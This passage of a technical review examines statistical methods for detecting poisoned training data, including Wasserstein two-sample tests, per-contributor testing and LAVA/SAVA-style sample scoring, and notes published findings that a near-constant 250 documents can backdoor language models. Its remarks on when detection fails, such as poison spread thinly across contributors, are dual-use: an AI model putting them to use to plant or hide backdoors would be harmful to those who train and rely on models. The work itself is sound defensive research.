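A signal of 0.05 can still be detectable against an error of 0.98, because distances between clean samples stay close to their average in any dimension. In *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2020) attribute the test's loss of power in high dimension to the slow concentration of Wasserstein distances, but only the average distance falls slowly. For data with diameter 1, Weed and Bach prove that the W1 distance between a sample and its distribution exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). With n = 10,000, the probability that it exceeds the average by more than about 0.012 is at most 5%. The defender can estimate the average clean distance by shuffling the data, whereas a cut-off taken from theory has to allow for the whole average as well as the variation around it. Wang and colleagues found such cut-offs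 conservative and used 100 permutations in their experiments.

Permutation fixes the false alarms, but power remains a problem because poison adds less to the measured distance than to the true one. Suppose the features have 512 independent coordinates with equal variance, and two random clean images lie about 10 apart. In so many dimensions, even the best-matched pairs are not much closer. If a trigger moves 5% of the training images by 1, the move is nearly perpendicular to the line between each image and its reference partner, so their distance grows from 10 to about √(10² + 1²), or 10.05. Averaged over the whole dataset, the measured distance rises by about 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

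Whether a test can detect an increase of 0.0025 depends on the spread of the clean distances. *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport*, a review of the statistical theory by del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues (2025), shows that the variance of W1 between a sample and a fixed distribution is at most σ²/n, where σ² is the total variance of the data. The same argument for two samples of 10,000 gives a standard deviation of at most 0.1 in this example. The real spread may be much smaller, so the plain test could still work, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

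A defender who knew the trigger's direction could easily detect 5% poison with the same data. Along that direction the two averages differ by 0.05, which is 11 times the standard error of the difference (0.0044). The shift would be 2.3 standard errors with 1% poison and only 0.2 with 0.1%. At 5% poison, then, the data contain plenty of evidence, but the full 512-dimensional distance makes poor use of it.

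### What projections and smoothing gain and lose

One remedy is to measure the distance in fewer dimensions. Tran and Schreuder prove that the sliced distance can detect differences whose size shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. For the plain distance, the corresponding worst-case rate is n^(−c/d) for some c > 1. The number of projections should grow in proportion to n, or their randomness limits the test.

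The faster rate applies to differences measured in the sliced distance, but slicing also shrinks those differences. In the 512-dimensional example, poisoning 5% of the data moves the average along a typical random direction by less than half a standard error. Averaging over many directions recovers some of the lost signal, but much less than one well-chosen direction would.

Tran and Schreuder's experiments are consistent with this. Their test distinguished a sample of handwritten sixes from one in which 15% of the digits were nines. It did worse than MMD when the two samples differed only in their means, though adding projections helped. A trigger that moves every poisoned image in the same direction produces such a difference in means, with far fewer than 15% of the images poisoned.

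Wang and colleagues search for the projection that makes the two samples look most different. Their error bound depends on k, the number of dimensions kept, instead of the original d. If the search finds the trigger's direction, the projection preserves the full size of the shift. *Two-Sample Test with Kernel Projected Wasserstein Distance*, a 2021 paper, extends the idea to nonlinear projections, which can detect differences that no linear projection shows.

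Searching for a direction that separates the samples can overfit, because among 512 dimensions there is always some direction in which two clean samples look different. A defender using a permutation test must therefore repeat the search after every shuffle, which is slow. Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, split the data instead. They use one part to learn a projection and then a neural network that approximates the best 1-Lipschitz function in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula. They use the other part to compare the function's averages over the two samples. Because the function was fixed beforehand, this comparison follows a known normal distribution when the samples are clean, so no shuffling is necessary. They try several projection sizes and sparsity levels and take the maximum result.

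Splitting works better when the dataset contains many poisoned samples. If a training set contains 50, an even split leaves about 25 for learning the function and about 25 for testing it.

No projection method has been best in every case. In Tran and Schreuder's comparison, the searched projection did best when two of 60 coordinates had a larger variance. The sliced test clearly beat the searched projection at telling points on a five-dimensional sphere from points inside it, where no single direction accounts for most of the difference.

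Entropic regularisation keeps all the dimensions but smooths the transport plan. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018) prove in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* that the sampling error of the smoothed cost falls like n^(−1/2). The constant in this rate still depends on the dimension d. It grows as the smoothing parameter ε shrinks, and it comes from a bound on the size of the smoothed potentials that grows like 1/ε to a power of roughly d/2. With a large ε the constant is not a problem, but the Sinkhorn divergence, a debiased version of the smoothed cost, then approaches an MMD.

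They also bound the gap between the smoothed and exact costs by an amount close to 2εd · log(1/ε) for small ε. With 512 dimensions, ε = 0.01 and data of diameter 1, their full formula gives about 36, although the exact distance can't exceed 1. The bound is useless there, but a permutation test doesn't need it, since every shuffle uses the same smoothing. The smoothed distance does still have to respond to the poison, and a defender can check that by planting some.

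### Tests for out-of-distribution data

Detecting out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those a model was trained on, is nearly the same problem. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) also starts from a mixture in which a small share of the data comes from a different distribution. It analyses a Wasserstein test whose power depends on √n times the distance. The power tends to 1 if that product grows without limit, but is no better than the false-alarm rate if the product tends to zero.

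For poisoned data, the product is √n · γ · W1(P, Q). If W1(P, Q) is around 1, the poison fraction γ has to be well above 1/√n for the test to detect it. That threshold is 1% for 10,000 samples and 0.1% for a million, although the number of poisoned samples it represents rises from 100 to 1,000. The fraction has to be higher still in high dimension, because √n times the distance between clean samples also grows with n, so the cut-off has to rise too.

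The experiments by Caron and colleagues provide little evidence about small amounts of poison. In their image test, half the inputs were handwritten digits and half were pictures of clothing. The Wasserstein score ranked a clothing image above a digit 85.3% of the time, compared with 84.8% for an entropy-based score. The Wasserstein score measured how far the classifier's output for a single image was from uniform, so the test concerned individual images rather than a shift in a dataset.

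### When a fixed number of documents is enough

A test that needs more poisoned samples as the dataset grows can miss an attack that needs only a fixed number. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

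The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

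If k of n documents are poisoned, the poison fraction is k/n and the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to k/√n. If k stays at 250, the test becomes ten times weaker each time the dataset grows a hundredfold. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is 155 million documents if clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens. Even if the direction of the shift is known and the reference dataset is equally large, each poisoned document would have to lie about 70 standard deviations from the clean average to move the dataset's average by one standard error. For the smallest model, the figure is about 15.

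Testing the whole dataset is therefore unsuitable for pretraining data. Documents full of gibberish may still be easy to spot individually, but Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and fluent German is not suspicious in itself.

### Testing contributor by contributor

The defender can test each contributor's data separately. Suppose 100 contributors each supply 500 of the 50,000 samples, and 50 of one contributor's samples are poisoned. These are 0.1% of the dataset but 10% of that contributor's data, so testing that data separately increases the signal a hundredfold, while the noise grows much less.

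The table shows the results of this calculation for a reference of 10,000 samples and poison displaced by one standard deviation along a direction the defender knows. The shift and its standard error are in standard deviations of the clean data.

| Data tested | False-alarm rate per test | Shift | Standard error | Chance of catching the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 samples | 5% | 0.001 | 0.011 | 6% |
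| The contributor's 500 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.046 | 70% |
| The contributor's 500 | 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.046 | 14% |

The last row shows the effect of running 100 tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, about five innocent contributors will set off an alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the defender can divide the rate by 100, but the chance of catching the poison then falls to one in seven. The stricter rate also requires at least 1,999 shuffles per contributor, because the original distance has to rank in the top 0.05%. If the poison were displaced by two standard deviations, the test would catch it about 80% of the time even at the stricter rate. A defender who has the resources to inspect five innocent contributors should keep the 5% rate.

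A contributor can also be a source such as Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open dataset for pretraining. Testing the Wikipedia portion separately raises the poison fraction by a factor of 24. For fine-tuning data, they suggest that poison could enter through outside contractors. A company will usually know which examples each contractor wrote, so it can test each contractor's examples separately.

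Honest contributors also differ from one another, so a test on one person's data will pick up their camera, subjects or writing style. A contributor's earlier, checked work is a better reference than a general sample, if there is enough of it. Splitting by contributor helps only if the poison is concentrated in a few accounts. If the same 50 poisoned samples arrive through 50 accounts with 500 samples each, the poison fraction in each account is 0.2%, and the tests are hardly better than a single test on the whole dataset.

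## Scoring single samples by their contribution to the distance

If an attacker spreads poison thinly over many contributors, tests on whole groups of samples will probably miss it. The defender can instead score each sample by how much it adds to the distance from the reference, and inspect the highest-scoring samples first. The best-known way to do this is *LAVA*, which Just and colleagues designed to value training data in general. Poisoned samples are one kind of low-value data in *LAVA*, alongside noisy images and mislabeled samples.

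### From a dataset to a ranking

*LAVA* works in six steps:

1. Train an encoder on the reference set alone. Just and colleagues train a PreActResNet18, a standard image network, from scratch and use its output as features.
2. Compute the ground cost between every training sample and every reference sample, using the class-wise cost that adds a label distance to the feature distance.
3. Solve the transport problem with entropic regularisation, at ε = 0.1.
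4. Read off the dual potential fᵢ of each training sample. The solver produces the potentials anyway, so this takes no extra work.
5. Subtract the average potential of the other N − 1 training samples. The result is the calibrated gradient, sᵢ = fᵢ − (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ.
6. Sort the samples by this score, from highest to lowest.

Scoring 100,000 ImageNet pictures took Just and colleagues 1 hour 54 minutes on a single graphics card. The fastest alternative they timed, which estimates a sample's worth from its nearest neighbours, took 4 hours 21 minutes.

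Step 5 subtracts the average of the other potentials because the potentials are determined only up to a constant. Adding the same constant to every fᵢ also adds it to that average, so the score doesn't change. Within one transport problem, the subtraction doesn't change the order of the samples, but it makes the scores add up to zero. Unless all the potentials are equal, some samples therefore have positive scores even in perfectly clean data.

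The sign convention matters when comparing papers or code. Just and colleagues define a sample's value as the negative of its calibrated gradient, so their lowest-value samples have the highest scores here.

### Why the potential measures a contribution

The haulier's income in the dual problem is Σᵢ fᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼbⱼ, and the limits on the prices don't depend on the masses. Suppose the mass at xᵢ grows by a small amount δ and the old prices are still optimal. The income then rises by fᵢδ, and so does the transport cost, which equals the largest possible income. But the masses must still add up to 1, so the other samples must lose a total mass of δ. If they lose it in equal shares, the distance changes by sᵢδ.

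The optimal prices also show what makes a potential high. Each training sample's potential satisfies

fᵢ = the minimum, over all reference samples j, of (cᵢⱼ − gⱼ).

If every delivery price gⱼ were zero, a training sample's potential would be the cost of reaching the nearest reference sample. The delivery prices differ because each reference sample can take only a fixed share of the mass. Where many training samples lie near only a few reference samples, gⱼ falls and the potentials of all the nearby training samples rise. This is how the surplus frogs in the class-imbalance experiment got poor scores, although each frog looked normal and a nearest-neighbour search would not have flagged it.

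The score is exact only while the old prices remain optimal. On subsets of CIFAR-10, Just and colleagues found that the prices remained optimal for changes of about 5% to 25% of a sample's mass in either direction, apparently regardless of dataset size. Removing a sample changes its mass by 100%, so the score only approximates the effect of removal. They plotted predicted against actual changes for two samples, from complete removal to duplication. The errors were small, but two samples are not much evidence.

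With exact potentials, the prediction never exceeds the true distance. For any fixed list of prices, the income is a linear function of the masses, and the transport cost is the largest of these incomes. A maximum of linear functions can only bend upwards, so the linear prediction lies on or below it. Removing a sample therefore reduces the distance by at most sᵢ/N, and often by less.

Removing many samples at once is a bigger problem, because each score is valid only while nearly all the other samples remain. If there are twice as many frogs as the reference implies, every frog can have a high score. A defender who deletes from the top of the list may keep deleting frogs long after the surplus is gone. It is safer to delete a small share, solve the transport problem again and rerank the rest.

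### Several sets of potentials can be optimal

In the four-point example, the reference set is {0, 1, 2, 3}, the training set is {0, 1, 2, 10}, and W1 is 7/4. Two optimal sets of potentials appeared earlier, and there are others. The table gives the calibrated gradients for three of them.

| Potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 10 | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | −4.33 | −3 | −1.67 | 9 |
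| 0, 0, 0, 7 | −2.33 | −2.33 | −2.33 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 0, 6 | −0.33 | −1.67 | −3 | 5 |

The point at 10 always ranks first, with a score between 5 and 9 for every optimal set of potentials. The order of the clean points depends on which optimal set the solver returns, and it is reversed between the top and bottom rows. A defender who inspects two samples will therefore look at 10 and then at either 2 or 0, and the data don't determine which.

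The scores 9 and 5 are the slopes of W1 for changes in opposite directions. Shifting a small total mass t from the other three points to the point at 10 raises W1 by 9t, while shifting t from that point to the others lowers W1 by only 5t. The distance has a kink at the current masses, so it has no single gradient there. Removing the point at 10 altogether lowers W1 from 1.75 to 0.5, a drop of 1.25, which matches the 5 × 1/4 predicted by the lower slope. The score of 9 would predict a drop of 2.25, which would make the distance negative.

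Just and colleagues deal with the free constant by dropping one redundant constraint from the transport problem. When they describe the exact range, they also assume that the solution is non-degenerate, which in effect means that the plan links all the samples into a single network. This assumption fails in the four-point example because the plan consists of four separate pairs.

Uniqueness can fail in the same way at full scale. With 50,000 training samples and 10,000 reference samples, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, and equal mass within each set, there is always an optimal plan that sends exactly five whole training samples to each reference sample. This plan splits the samples into 10,000 separate groups. If it is the only optimal plan, the potentials in one group can shift slightly relative to those in the others without changing the total, so the exact potentials are not unique.

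With 9,999 reference samples, the potentials would be unique apart from the free constant, because no group of whole samples would balance except the entire dataset. But dropping one reference sample hardly changes how the distance depends on the mass of each sample. The slope may still change sharply after a tiny change in mass, so even a unique score may not reliably predict the effect of removing a sample.

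*KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival scoring method, tested how much this affects the ranking. It compared *LAVA*'s scores with leave-one-out ranks, which come from removing each sample in turn and recomputing the distance. Only 60% of *LAVA*'s top 100 samples were in the leave-one-out top 100. In the four-point example, the outlier's score ranges from 5 to 9 depending on the choice of potentials, but the outlier always ranks first, so the paper's conclusion that the scores can vary arbitrarily goes too far. The ranking is least trustworthy among samples with similar scores, which are often near a cut-off.

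### What regularisation settles, and what it doesn't

Entropic regularisation removes the ambiguity because the smoothed problem has only one set of potentials, apart from the free constant. In the four-point example with ε = 0.1, they are almost exactly 0, 0, 0 and 7, so the point at 10 gets a score of 7, halfway between the two slopes. The potentials of the clean points now differ, but only by about two millionths, so their order is not meaningful.

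Just and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the regularised problem recovers the exact ranking. They based this on a theorem that the difference between two samples' exact scores can be calculated from the regularised solution alone, by adding correction terms to the regularised scores. They took these terms to be negligible at ε = 0.1.

Kessler and colleagues found two mistakes in the proof. It leaves a factor out of the entropy term, which turns a logarithm into a reciprocal. It also ignores the requirement that a transport plan can't contain negative amounts. For training samples i and k of equal mass and any reference sample j, the corrected relation, with the signs used here, is

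fᵢ − fₖ = uᵢ − uₖ − ε log(πᵢⱼ/πₖⱼ) + hₖⱼ − hᵢⱼ.

Here u stands for the regularised potentials, π for the regularised plan, and hᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ − fᵢ − gⱼ for the direct cost of a route minus the price the potentials assign to it. Multiplying the difference in potentials by N/(N − 1) gives the difference in scores.

The gap h contains the exact potentials, so finding it generally means solving the unregularised problem that the defender wanted to avoid. The four-point example shows how much h can affect the result. With ε = 0.1, the regularised potentials of the training points 10 and 0 differ by 7. Using the reference point 3 as j, the logarithmic term reduces this difference by 3, to 4. The gap h is zero for the route from 10 to 3, but 6, 3 or 0 for the route from 0 to 3, depending on the choice among the three exact solutions. The exact difference is therefore 10, 7 or 4, and the regularised solution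 does not determine which.

The claim of exact ranking therefore fails. If the exact potentials are unique, samples with very different scores will keep their order when ε is small, but samples with nearly equal scores may swap places. If the potentials aren't unique, there is no single exact ranking to recover. Kessler and colleagues still write that the exact difference follows from the regularised solution plus terms that scale with ε, but h neither comes from that solution nor scales with ε.

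The regularised scores are still a reasonable approximation for finding poison, and a sample far from everything in the reference will usually rank near the top. However, the theorem doesn't justify treating a small difference in score as meaningful. Whether ε = 0.1 is small also depends on the scale of the ground cost, so rescaling the features changes how much smoothing the same setting applies.

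### Scoring a large dataset in batches

*LAVA* has to hold the whole cost matrix in memory. Kessler and colleagues calculate that this takes 74 GB for 100,000 samples in each dataset and 7,450 GB for a million. They could not run *LAVA* on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with their 12 GB graphics cards, although Just and colleagues had done so with 16 GB.

Their method, *SAVA*, divides both datasets into batches and solves transport problems at two levels:

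1. Pair every training batch Bᵢ with every reference batch B′ⱼ. For each pair, solve the transport problem between their samples and keep the distance and the calibrated gradients.
2. Put the distances into a small table, with one row per training batch and one column per reference batch.
3. Use this table as the ground cost of a second transport problem, in which the batches themselves are the points. Its solution is a plan P, where Pᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from batch Bᵢ to batch B′ⱼ.
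4. Combine the results. The score of a sample z in batch Bᵢ is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ(z), where sᵢⱼ(z) is its calibrated gradient in the problem between Bᵢ and B′ⱼ.

A sample's score is thus a weighted sum over all the reference batches, with more weight on those that receive more mass from the sample's own batch. With 50,000 training samples, 10,000 reference samples and batches of 1,024, there are 49 × 10 = 490 small problems. Each needs a table of about a million costs, or 8 MB. Batching saves memory rather than time, because the method still has to compare every training sample with every reference sample.

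The weights seem to help. Kessler and colleagues also tried a simpler version of *SAVA* that averages the scores over the reference batches with equal weights. It did about as well as *SAVA* in most of their tests at the default batch size, but much worse with very small or very large batches. *SAVA*'s own results levelled off at batches of about 1,024. *SAVA* also scored the roughly one million images in Clothing1M, and removing the worst-scored images raised a classifier's accuracy from 67.6% to 70.0%.

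The distance that *SAVA* computes can't be smaller than the ordinary transport distance between the same datasets. Its plans within and between batches combine into one valid plan for all the samples, and the ordinary distance is the smallest that any valid plan gives. *SAVA* is limited to some of these plans, because all the samples in a batch have to divide their mass among the reference batches in the same proportions.

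The batched distance can exceed W1 by an amount that depends on how the samples are batched. For example, if the reference batches are {0, 1} and {2, 3} and the training batches are {0, 1} and {2, 10}, the batched distance is 1.75, the same as W1. If the same training points are batched as {0, 10} and {1, 2}, the batched distance is 2.75. A defender who uses the batched distance to flag a poisoned dataset should therefore compare it only with batched distances computed with the same batch size.

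The argument also requires batches of equal size, because *SAVA* gives every batch the same mass. With 50,000 samples, the last batch has only 848, so each of its samples carries about a fifth more mass than a sample in any other batch. This distortion is small, but it would be large if the last batch held ten samples.

For a defender, the order of the data matters more. The calibrated gradients in each small problem add up to zero, so *SAVA* compares a sample only with the rest of its batch. Suppose clean samples have a potential of 1 and poisoned ones a potential of 6. In a batch of 1,000 with ten poisoned samples, each of the ten scores about 4.95 before the weighting. If 900 are poisoned, each poisoned sample scores about 0.5, and unusual clean samples in other batches could easily rank above them. *SAVA* also computes potentials for whole batches, which would show that this batch is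 far from the reference, but the sample scores don't use them. A dataset stored contributor by contributor could produce such batches, so the defender should shuffle it first.

### Later scoring methods

Several recent papers use the calibrated gradient unchanged. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) uses it to find noisy samples in a setting built on federated learning, where the data stay with their owners. *CAVA* (2026) uses it as a baseline for data with complementary labels, which name a class the sample does not belong to.

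*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) converts the potentials into training weights instead of a list of samples to inspect. Each sample's weight is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where a smaller τ lowers the weight of high-potential samples more sharply. With potentials of 0, 0, 0 and 7 and τ = 2, the outlier gets about 3% of the weight of a clean point. The method needs no cut-off, but poisoned samples stay in the training set and keep some influence.

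They also handle labels differently, by forbidding transport between samples with different labels. A dog labelled "cat" then has to travel to the reference cats, and its features alone give it a high transport cost. This avoids the label distances in the class-wise cost, which take a lot of computation. But it also splits the problem into a separate one for each class, each with its own free constant, so a defender who uses the idea for ranking should centre the potentials within each class before comparing samples across classes. The paper addresses wrong labels and misleading correlations, such as waterbirds that nearly always appear on water, and not deliberate poison.

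*TimeLAVA* (Liu, Quan and colleagues, 2026) scores stretches of a time series, such as a hospital monitor's readings. It uses unbalanced transport, which can leave some mass unmatched or create some, with a penalty set by a parameter κ. Ordinary transport has to match all the mass, however far it must move. To compute the score, *TimeLAVA* replaces each potential f with κ(1 − exp(−f/κ)) before subtracting the average of the others. This keeps the order of the potentials but caps them at κ. With κ = 5, a potential of 7 becomes 3.8 and a potential of 70 becomes 5, so one extreme reading can't dominate the average.

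Unbalanced transport also removes the ambiguity in the exact potentials. Raising all the potentials on one side and lowering those on the other by the same amount now changes the penalties, so only one set of potentials is optimal. Liu and colleagues state that the regularised ranking approaches the exact one as ε shrinks, and this claim is better supported than the similar one for *LAVA* because a single exact ranking exists. They tested the method on anomalies, data pruning and wrong labels, but whether it helps against poison is an open question.

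Zhu and colleagues abandon transport for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel distance that levels off for far-away points. Their feature score for a training sample is

(average similarity to the reference samples) − (average similarity to the other training samples),

and low scores are suspicious. The formula needs no solver, has only one answer and is cheap to update when new data arrive. Its top 100 overlapped with the true leave-one-out top 100 by 99%. In a test on noisy film reviews it matched, with 30 reference samples, the accuracy that *LAVA* reached with 9,000. For labels, they add a second term that measures how far the given label is from the prediction of a classifier trained on the reference. The paper's formulas disagree about the sign of this term. It has to lower the score of a mislabelled sample, or the ranking will favour wrong labels.

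The 99% overlap is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. It shows that the score predicts well how removing a sample changes the distance, but a poisoned sample may change the distance very little. MMD also responds to a different kind of oddity. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the clean points 0, 1 and 2 of the four-point example score 0.19, 0.18 and 0.34, while the point at 10 ranks last with a score of 0 because it resembles nothing in either set. In a large dataset, however, the two averages nearly cancel for ordinary clean samples too, so their scores are also close to 0 and a lone outlier is hard to tell apart from them.

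If hundreds of poisoned samples share a trigger that the encoder picks up, they resemble one another more than they resemble the reference, and their MMD scores turn negative. The MMD score therefore suits backdoors with many similar samples, while the transport score can also pick out a single sample that lies far from everything in the reference. Both scores take little compute and can use the same features, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can compute both and inspect the top-ranked samples from each.

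## Setting the cut-off and reading the published detection rates

To turn a ranking into a detector, the defender chooses a cut-off, deletes or inspects every sample ranked above it, and trains on the rest. A cut-off further down the list catches more poison but also removes more clean data. Published detection rates depend heavily on where the researchers put the cut-off and how much poison they planted.

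### Where to cut the ranking

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, such as removing the top 10% whatever the scores are. The defender knows in advance how much data will go, but loses it even if the dataset is clean. If the defender removes a share b of the data and catches a share r of the poison, the precision is

rγ / b,

which can't exceed γ/b. With 1% poison and a 10% budget, at least nine in ten of the removed samples are clean, even if the ranking is perfect. If the budget is smaller than γ, some poison has to stay.

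A second option is to score clean samples and set the cut-off at a quantile of their scores. For a transport detector, the defender holds out some trusted samples before training the encoder, mixes them into the training set and scores everything against the remaining trusted samples, which serve as the reference. A cut-off that 1% of the held-out samples exceed should then remove about 1% of the clean training samples. The held-out samples can't also be in the reference, because each would match its own copy exactly and get a score that makes it look unusually clean.

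This rule uses up trusted samples. With 99 held out, a cut-off at their highest score removes 1% of the clean data on average, but about one time in twenty it removes more than 3%. With 999 held out and the cut-off at the tenth-highest score, about one time in twenty it removes more than 1.6%. The rule also protects only clean samples that resemble the held-out ones, so images from a new type of camera may still be removed.

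The false-alarm rate can also differ from its target, as it did for RPP. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) set the cut-off to flag a quarter of their clean validation images. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged an average of only 13.6% of the clean training images. Again, the likely reason is that the model had trained on the training images but not on the validation images.

A defender can also set the cut-off at a gap in the scores. In the four-point example with potentials 0, 0, 0 and 7, the outlier scores 7 and the other points −2.33, so the cut-off clearly belongs between them. In a large dataset, though, clean scores usually tail off gradually, and the scores of subtle poison fall within that tail. Even clean data has a largest gap between neighbouring scores, so the defender also needs to set a minimum gap size.

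*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to whole classes. It measures how strongly each class deviates from its clean reference, subtracts the median across classes and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. It then checks individual samples only in classes that score above 10. On three unpoisoned datasets no class reached 10, so the detector removed nothing. A fixed budget would have removed clean samples from all three. However, the rule works only if most classes are clean, and *SCR* assumes that the attacker has a single target class.

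Retraining can help find the cut-off for ordinary bad data. Just and colleagues added strong noise to 12,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and *LAVA* ranked all of them among the first 15,000. When they removed images in that order and retrained, accuracy dropped suddenly at about 15,000, because only clean images were left to remove. This doesn't work for a backdoor, because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on clean images. The attack success rate would show when the backdoor had gone, but the defender needs the trigger to measure it.

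### What a detection rate counts

Just and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of removed samples that are bad, which is precision. But some of their figures can only be recall. In their feature-collision test, for example, they report a detection rate of 80% after removing 11,000 images. The dataset contained only 50 poisoned images, so the precision can't have been above 0.5%.

Their figures for images placed in the wrong class, by contrast, must be precision. They removed one class from the label set and spread its 5,000 images evenly over the other nine. When that class was deer, about 556 of its images ended up among the trucks, and the detection rate in the first 500 images inspected was 94%. If that rate were recall, they would have found 522 deer, more than the number of images inspected. It must therefore mean that 470 of the 500 images were deer, which is 85% of those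 hidden among the trucks. For cats among dogs, a rate of about 45% means about 225 cats, or 40% of those hidden. Random inspection within the class would have given a precision of 10%.

Kessler and colleagues use "detection rate" to mean recall in the first quarter of the ranking. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which tests detectors that judge whole models, it means the share of backdoored models that a detector recognises. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) avoids the confusion by reporting recall and precision separately. It also reports overall accuracy, which is not very informative by itself because, when 5% of the samples are poisoned, a detector that flags nothing still classifies 95% of them correctly.

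Many papers on backdoors give the true positive rate (TPR), which is another name for recall, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of clean samples flagged. The precision follows from both and the poison fraction:

precision = γ · TPR / (γ · TPR + (1 − γ) · FPR).

A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 68% when 10% of the data is poisoned, 16% when 1% is poisoned, and below 2% when 0.1% is poisoned.

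The cut-off can change the published figures just as much. In a test by Lin and colleagues, Spectral Signatures, a spectral-filtering detector, had a TPR of 93.1% and an FPR of 5.6% against BadNets. Li and colleagues report a TPR of 38.9% and an FPR of 51.2% with 10% poison, which means the detector flagged half of all the images (0.1 × 38.9% + 0.9 × 51.2% ≈ 50%). At 5% poison it again flagged half, but caught 97.7% of the poison. The high FPR therefore reflects the share of images the detector was set to flag, and a smaller share would have lowered the FPR without changing how the detector ranked the images.

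### *LAVA* on planted poison

Just and colleagues tested *LAVA* on three main cases of planted poison, each with at least 10,000 clean reference images. In the first, they stamped a square trigger on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and relabelled them as aeroplanes. In the second, they used GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs, and blended a cartoon picture into 1,764 relabelled images. In the third, the feature-collision attack, they blended a single cat picture into 50 frog images and kept the label "frog". The table gives their results as numbers of images.

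| Test | Poisoned images | Images removed | Poison removed | Expected from random removal | Clean images lost | Poison left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square trigger, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 of 50,000 | 10,000 | at least 2,000 | 500 | at most 8,000 | at most 500 | at least 20% |
| Blended trigger, GTSRB | 1,764 of 35,888 | 5,000 | 1,764 | 246 | 3,236 | 0 | 35% |
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 | 11,000 | 40 | 11 | 10,960 | 10 | 0.4% |

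Detection worked best on the blended trigger. This trigger covers the whole image and the poisoned images are also mislabelled, so both terms of the class-wise cost rise. The next-best method, nearest-neighbour, had to remove about 11,000 examples to find all the poison.

With the square trigger, up to 500 poisoned images would remain among 40,000, or 1.25% of the new training set. That may be enough for a working backdoor, since several of the attacks Yang and colleagues tested poisoned only 500 CIFAR-10 images and succeeded more than 80% of the time. When Just and colleagues removed images and retrained the models, the attack success rate began to fall early with *LAVA*'s ranking, but only after over 13,000 removals with the other rankings.

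*LAVA* ranked the feature-collision poison nearly as well as the square trigger. It found 3.6 times as much poison as random removal would have, compared with at least 4 times for the square trigger. Its precision was much lower mainly because the poison was 50 times rarer. The best competing method had to remove roughly 27,500 images to find the same number of poisoned ones, 40.

Inspecting the 11,000 images by eye instead of deleting them would save the clean ones, but staff would have to look at 275 images for each poisoned one. If they did as well as the labellers in the study by Zeng and colleagues, they would recognise only five or six of the 40 poisoned images.

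Deleting the images weakened the attack. The retrained model's confidence that the target cat was a frog fell below 40%. But with ten classes, "frog" could still be the most likely class at that level, so the drop doesn't show that the attack failed.

These tests leave out clean-label backdoors. Just and colleagues tried two more triggers on CIFAR-10, a blended picture and a watermark, and again report good detection, but they changed the labels in both cases. They attribute the good results to the attacks altering both the image and the label, whereas a clean-label backdoor alters only the image.

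Another result in *LAVA* can't be right as printed. The paper says its method found all the noisy images in MNIST within the first 14,000, after noise was added to 25% of the dataset. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 15,000 would have been noisy.

Zhu and colleagues have since tested *LAVA* against their own method, using BadNets and feature-collision attacks on CIFAR-10. The two methods did about equally well, with *LAVA* slightly ahead early in the feature-collision ranking. This is useful support for *LAVA* because it comes from a team proposing a competing method.

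### *SAVA* and the first quarter of the ranking

Kessler and colleagues poisoned more of the data and inspected more of the ranking. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and counted how many of those 5,000 images *SAVA* placed in the first quarter of its ranking, or 12,500 images. If all 5,000 were there, precision would be 40%, and removing that quarter would also discard 7,500 clean images. Removing the same number of images at random would give a recall of 25% on average.

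*SAVA* reports that its method kept a high detection rate on the full dataset for both a square trigger and feature collision. The trigger attack added a square of 10 × 10 pixels, about a tenth of the image, and relabelled the images as aeroplanes. The nearest-neighbour method also handled the trigger attack but struggled with feature collision.

Their feature-collision test is weak evidence of how well the method detects poison as rare as Just and colleagues used. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of frogs. If 10% refers to the whole dataset, as the description suggests, they poisoned every frog image, whereas Just and colleagues poisoned one in a hundred. With no clean frog images left, the whole class would look wrong, which would raise the label cost of every poisoned image.

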